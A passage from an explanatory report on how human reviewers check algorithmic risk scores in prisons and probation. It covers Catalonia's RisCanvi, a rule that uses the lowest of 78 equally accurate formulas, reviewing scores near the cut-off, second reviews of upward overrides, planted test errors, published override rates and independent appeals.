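Research has not established that reviewers use this information well. Sterz and colleagues report that showing reviewers how confident a system is in its output has had inconsistent effects. They describe a more structured alternative, in which the software offers a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software can decide by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this made the combined decisions of people and software more accurate. A prison version might display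 "medium or high" for a borderline prisoner and let an officer choose, but nobody appears to have tested one.

The admissions experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about how experts use uncertain scores. Admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chance of admission.

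The officers had essays, references and school records to read, and the university used no score as a cut-off. The result therefore suggests that reviewers who have a full file can limit the effect of arbitrary differences between models. Such review does not help applicants whom software rejects before an officer opens their file. The result also does not show that the officers were right to give the score so little weight.

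### Equally accurate models that rate the same prisoner differently

Singh and Castillo used prison records to study the same problem in Catalonia, which has used RisCanvi since 2009. The tool uses 43 facts to predict whether someone will return to prison for a new offence within five years of release. Staff consider its low, medium or high rating when they assess a prisoner, and their assessments inform court decisions on parole and prison conditions.

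The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and used the earlier ones to build simple scoring formulas, like the sum that produced Lee's 40%. They required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a score. Their search produced 78 formulas with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups.

The 78 formulas weighted the same facts quite differently, but when the researchers applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019, all of the formulas gave the same result for nearly 70% of those people. Two formulas picked at random gave the same result for a given person 91% of the time. Most of the differences were for people close to the cut-off.

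For those people, the rating could depend on the choice of formula. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas produces, a rule Castillo (2026) summarized in a November post as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". Under this rule, a prisoner counts as likely to return only if all 78 formulas agree.

Their error rates show what the rule would do. About 290 of every 1,000 people released in 2019 returned to prison within five years, which gives these approximate results per 1,000 people:

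| Method | Rated likely to return, but did not | Returned, but the method missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Existing RisCanvi tool | 37 | 244 |
| Typical new formula, before the search for fairer ones | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from the 78 formulas | 197 | 90 |

Compared with a typical new formula, the lowest-risk rule avoids about 108 false alarms but misses 41 more people who return. By the test in the section on thresholds, the rule is worthwhile if missing one of those people is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is four times as bad should reject the rule, at least in this comparison.

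RisCanvi, the existing tool, misses most of the people who return but raises few false alarms. Replacing it with the new formulas and the lowest-risk rule would increase false alarms about fivefold. The rule is more lenient than other ways of using the new formulas, but many prisoners would still get a worse rating than they get now.

Some of the benefit may also come from leniency alone. Taking the lowest of 78 scores has much the same effect as raising the cut-off, and adding formulas can lower the result but never raise it. An agency considering the rule should compare it with a single formula whose cut-off is high enough to flag the same number of people.

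Singh and Castillo also give a legal argument for the rule. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour before conditional release. They argue that because the law accepts that this judgment is uncertain, the authorities should resolve doubt in the prisoner's favour, as courts do in criminal trials. The comparison is limited because a trial concerns something that either happened or did not, while every forecast involves doubt. The principle therefore does not settle how much doubt is enough to decide in the prisoner's favour.

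The proposed rule applies to burdens, such as refusing parole, but not to help. If a course requires a minimum score, giving Lee the lowest available score could exclude him from treatment he needs. An agency that uses one score for both purposes would have to apply the rule only when imposing burdens.

They also tested only the predictions. They call for research on how staff understand the new scores and whether their decisions improve. The results come from one prison system, and other tools may disagree more often.

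### Reviewing everyone near the cut-off

If models disagree mainly near the cut-off, it makes sense for reviewers to focus there. Small mistakes in a person's record also matter most there. An agency could require a full review of everyone whose score falls within a set distance of the cut-off, on either side, before the result takes effect.

In an invented example, software scores 1,000 people for a course, and 120 of them are within five percentage points of the cut-off. If each review takes 30 minutes, reviewing those 120 takes 60 hours and costs £2,400 at £40 an hour. Reviewing everyone would take 500 hours.

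The agency has to define a wrong result before it can judge whether this is worthwhile. A reviewer cannot know who would have reoffended, so in this example a result is wrong if a false or outdated fact has put someone on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose that 24 of the 120 people have wrong results, that correcting a wrong result is worth £1,000, and that changing a right result to a wrong one costs £1,000.

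If *c* is the share of wrong results the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of right results the reviewer spoils, review pays when:

24 × *c* × £1,000 − 96 × *s* × £1,000 > £2,400

The share of errors a reviewer must catch depends heavily on how many new ones they create:

| Right results spoiled | Wrong results the reviewer must correct to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 3% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% |

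A reviewer who changes results at random is as likely to spoil any given right result as to correct any given wrong one. Because there are four right results for every wrong one, that reviewer spoils, on average, four results for each one corrected.

Higher stakes make the staff time easier to justify but do not make up for poor judgement. Suppose the score decided who got a parole hearing, and each error cost £10,000. For review to be worthwhile, a reviewer who wrongly changed 3% of correct results would need to fix only 13% of the incorrect ones, while a reviewer who wrongly changed 10% would need to fix 41%.

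Errors are rarer outside the band. If 2% of the other 880 results are wrong, about 18 people are affected. Reviewing all 880 would cost £17,600. If each error costs £1,000, the reviewer would have to correct every one and introduce none to break even. A reviewer who wrongly changed 3% of the correct results would introduce about 26 new errors, more than the original 18.

The band would not help those 18 people, so anyone outside it should still be able to ask for a review. The agency should also check a random sample of results far from the cut-off, since a programming fault can affect people at any score.

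A five-point band may be too narrow. In the invented tool from the first section, entering one of Lee's sanctions twice changed his score by three or four points, but wrongly recording alcohol misuse would change it by 11. The band would catch many duplicate sanctions but miss many false records of alcohol misuse. An agency could set the width by changing one fact at a time in real records and measuring how much common mistakes change the score.

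### A second reviewer for upward overrides

A second reviewer could stop some mistaken upward overrides before they restrict someone, and might also reduce racial disparities. According to Lee, Alvero and colleagues, Albright found that Kentucky judges more often replaced lenient recommendations with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

In US federal probation, overrides made predictions worse even though a supervisor had to approve each one. Supervisors have little reason to object to an override if they fear the same bad press as the officer.

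But requiring approval does not necessarily prevent useful overrides. The child welfare staff in Pennsylvania needed a supervisor's approval to reject a score, yet they rejected wrong scores more often than right ones. They may have had better information, or their supervisors may have been more willing to challenge or support them.

Review of an override would be stronger if a second person rated the case without seeing the first officer's decision. The override would stand only if both chose the higher level. Otherwise, the original level would apply. This should reduce the pressure to agree with a colleague, but both reviewers could still share the same bias.

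Requiring a second review of upward overrides can take substantial staff time. In the Ontario study of 40,539 people, staff made roughly 5,900 upward overrides, and a 30-minute second review of each would have taken more than 2,900 hours. The rule would also make it harder for staff to disagree with a score they think is too low, which conflicts with the fifth condition for meaningful review. An agency can justify that because a mistaken upward override harms the prisoner, but it should watch for officers who start changing the inputs instead of overriding the score.

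### Planting errors to test reviewers

People who work with a reliable system gradually stop checking it. Sterz and colleagues call this "learned carelessness" and note that turning to other tasks can be reasonable when the system is nearly always right. Planted errors give reviewers a reason to keep checking and let the agency measure what they catch.

Sterz and colleagues also report that people can become better at finding errors if their training exposes them to a system's mistakes, though the research they cite is about controlling industrial processes. A probation service could train officers in a similar way, using a realistic file in which the score wrongly counts another person's conviction.

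A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well an individual officer catches errors. If an officer catches six of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. If an office catches 60 of 200, the estimate is still 30%, but the margin is only about six points either way. The results are therefore better for judging the review process than for ranking staff. Using them for discipline could also lead officers to override more scores to be safe.

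The agency has to write convincing test cases and keep them out of real people's records. The cases also need a range of faults, because an office that catches every wrong birth date may still miss an outdated assessment of someone's drinking.

### Publishing how often staff change results

Published override rates could help outsiders notice that a prison never changes a recommendation or changes many more for one ethnic group. The Canadian auditors found the gap between Indigenous and non-Indigenous women only by separating overrides by group and direction, since a single national rate would not have shown it.

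A useful publication would show upward and downward overrides separately, by group and by office, and compare later outcomes where possible. It would also report how many planted errors staff caught, because two offices that each change 5% of results may change very different ones.

No study appears to have tested whether publishing override rates improves review. The main risk is that staff treat the rate as a target. Virginia's 15% guideline encouraged some officers to avoid recording overrides, and a published league table could do the same. Small prisons may also have to combine several years of figures so that readers cannot identify individual prisoners.

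### An appeal to someone independent

An independent reviewer has less reason to defend the original decision. A prisoner can also contribute information that officers lack, such as whether he committed the offence on his record or finished a course that nobody logged. Singh and Castillo cite an investigation of American risk tools that found record-keeping errors contributed to parole refusals despite prisoners' progress in rehabilitation.

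Appeals help only the people who use them, and prisoners usually cannot see the formula that produced their score. Many of the staff who assess them cannot see it either. Singh and Castillo describe the lowest-risk rule as a built-in appeal because it gives everyone near the cut-off the same result as a successful objection. But the rule cannot correct a false conviction, since all 78 formulas would use the same false fact.

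An appeal is worth having only if it can change the score as well as the decision, and if it finishes before the course or hearing takes place. It also needs someone who can recalculate the score, because otherwise an error like OxRec's would probably go unnoticed.

An appeals body could also see patterns across cases that an individual reviewer cannot. If several prisoners complain about the same input, it could ask the agency to test that input and recalculate the scores of everyone affected, including those who never appealed.
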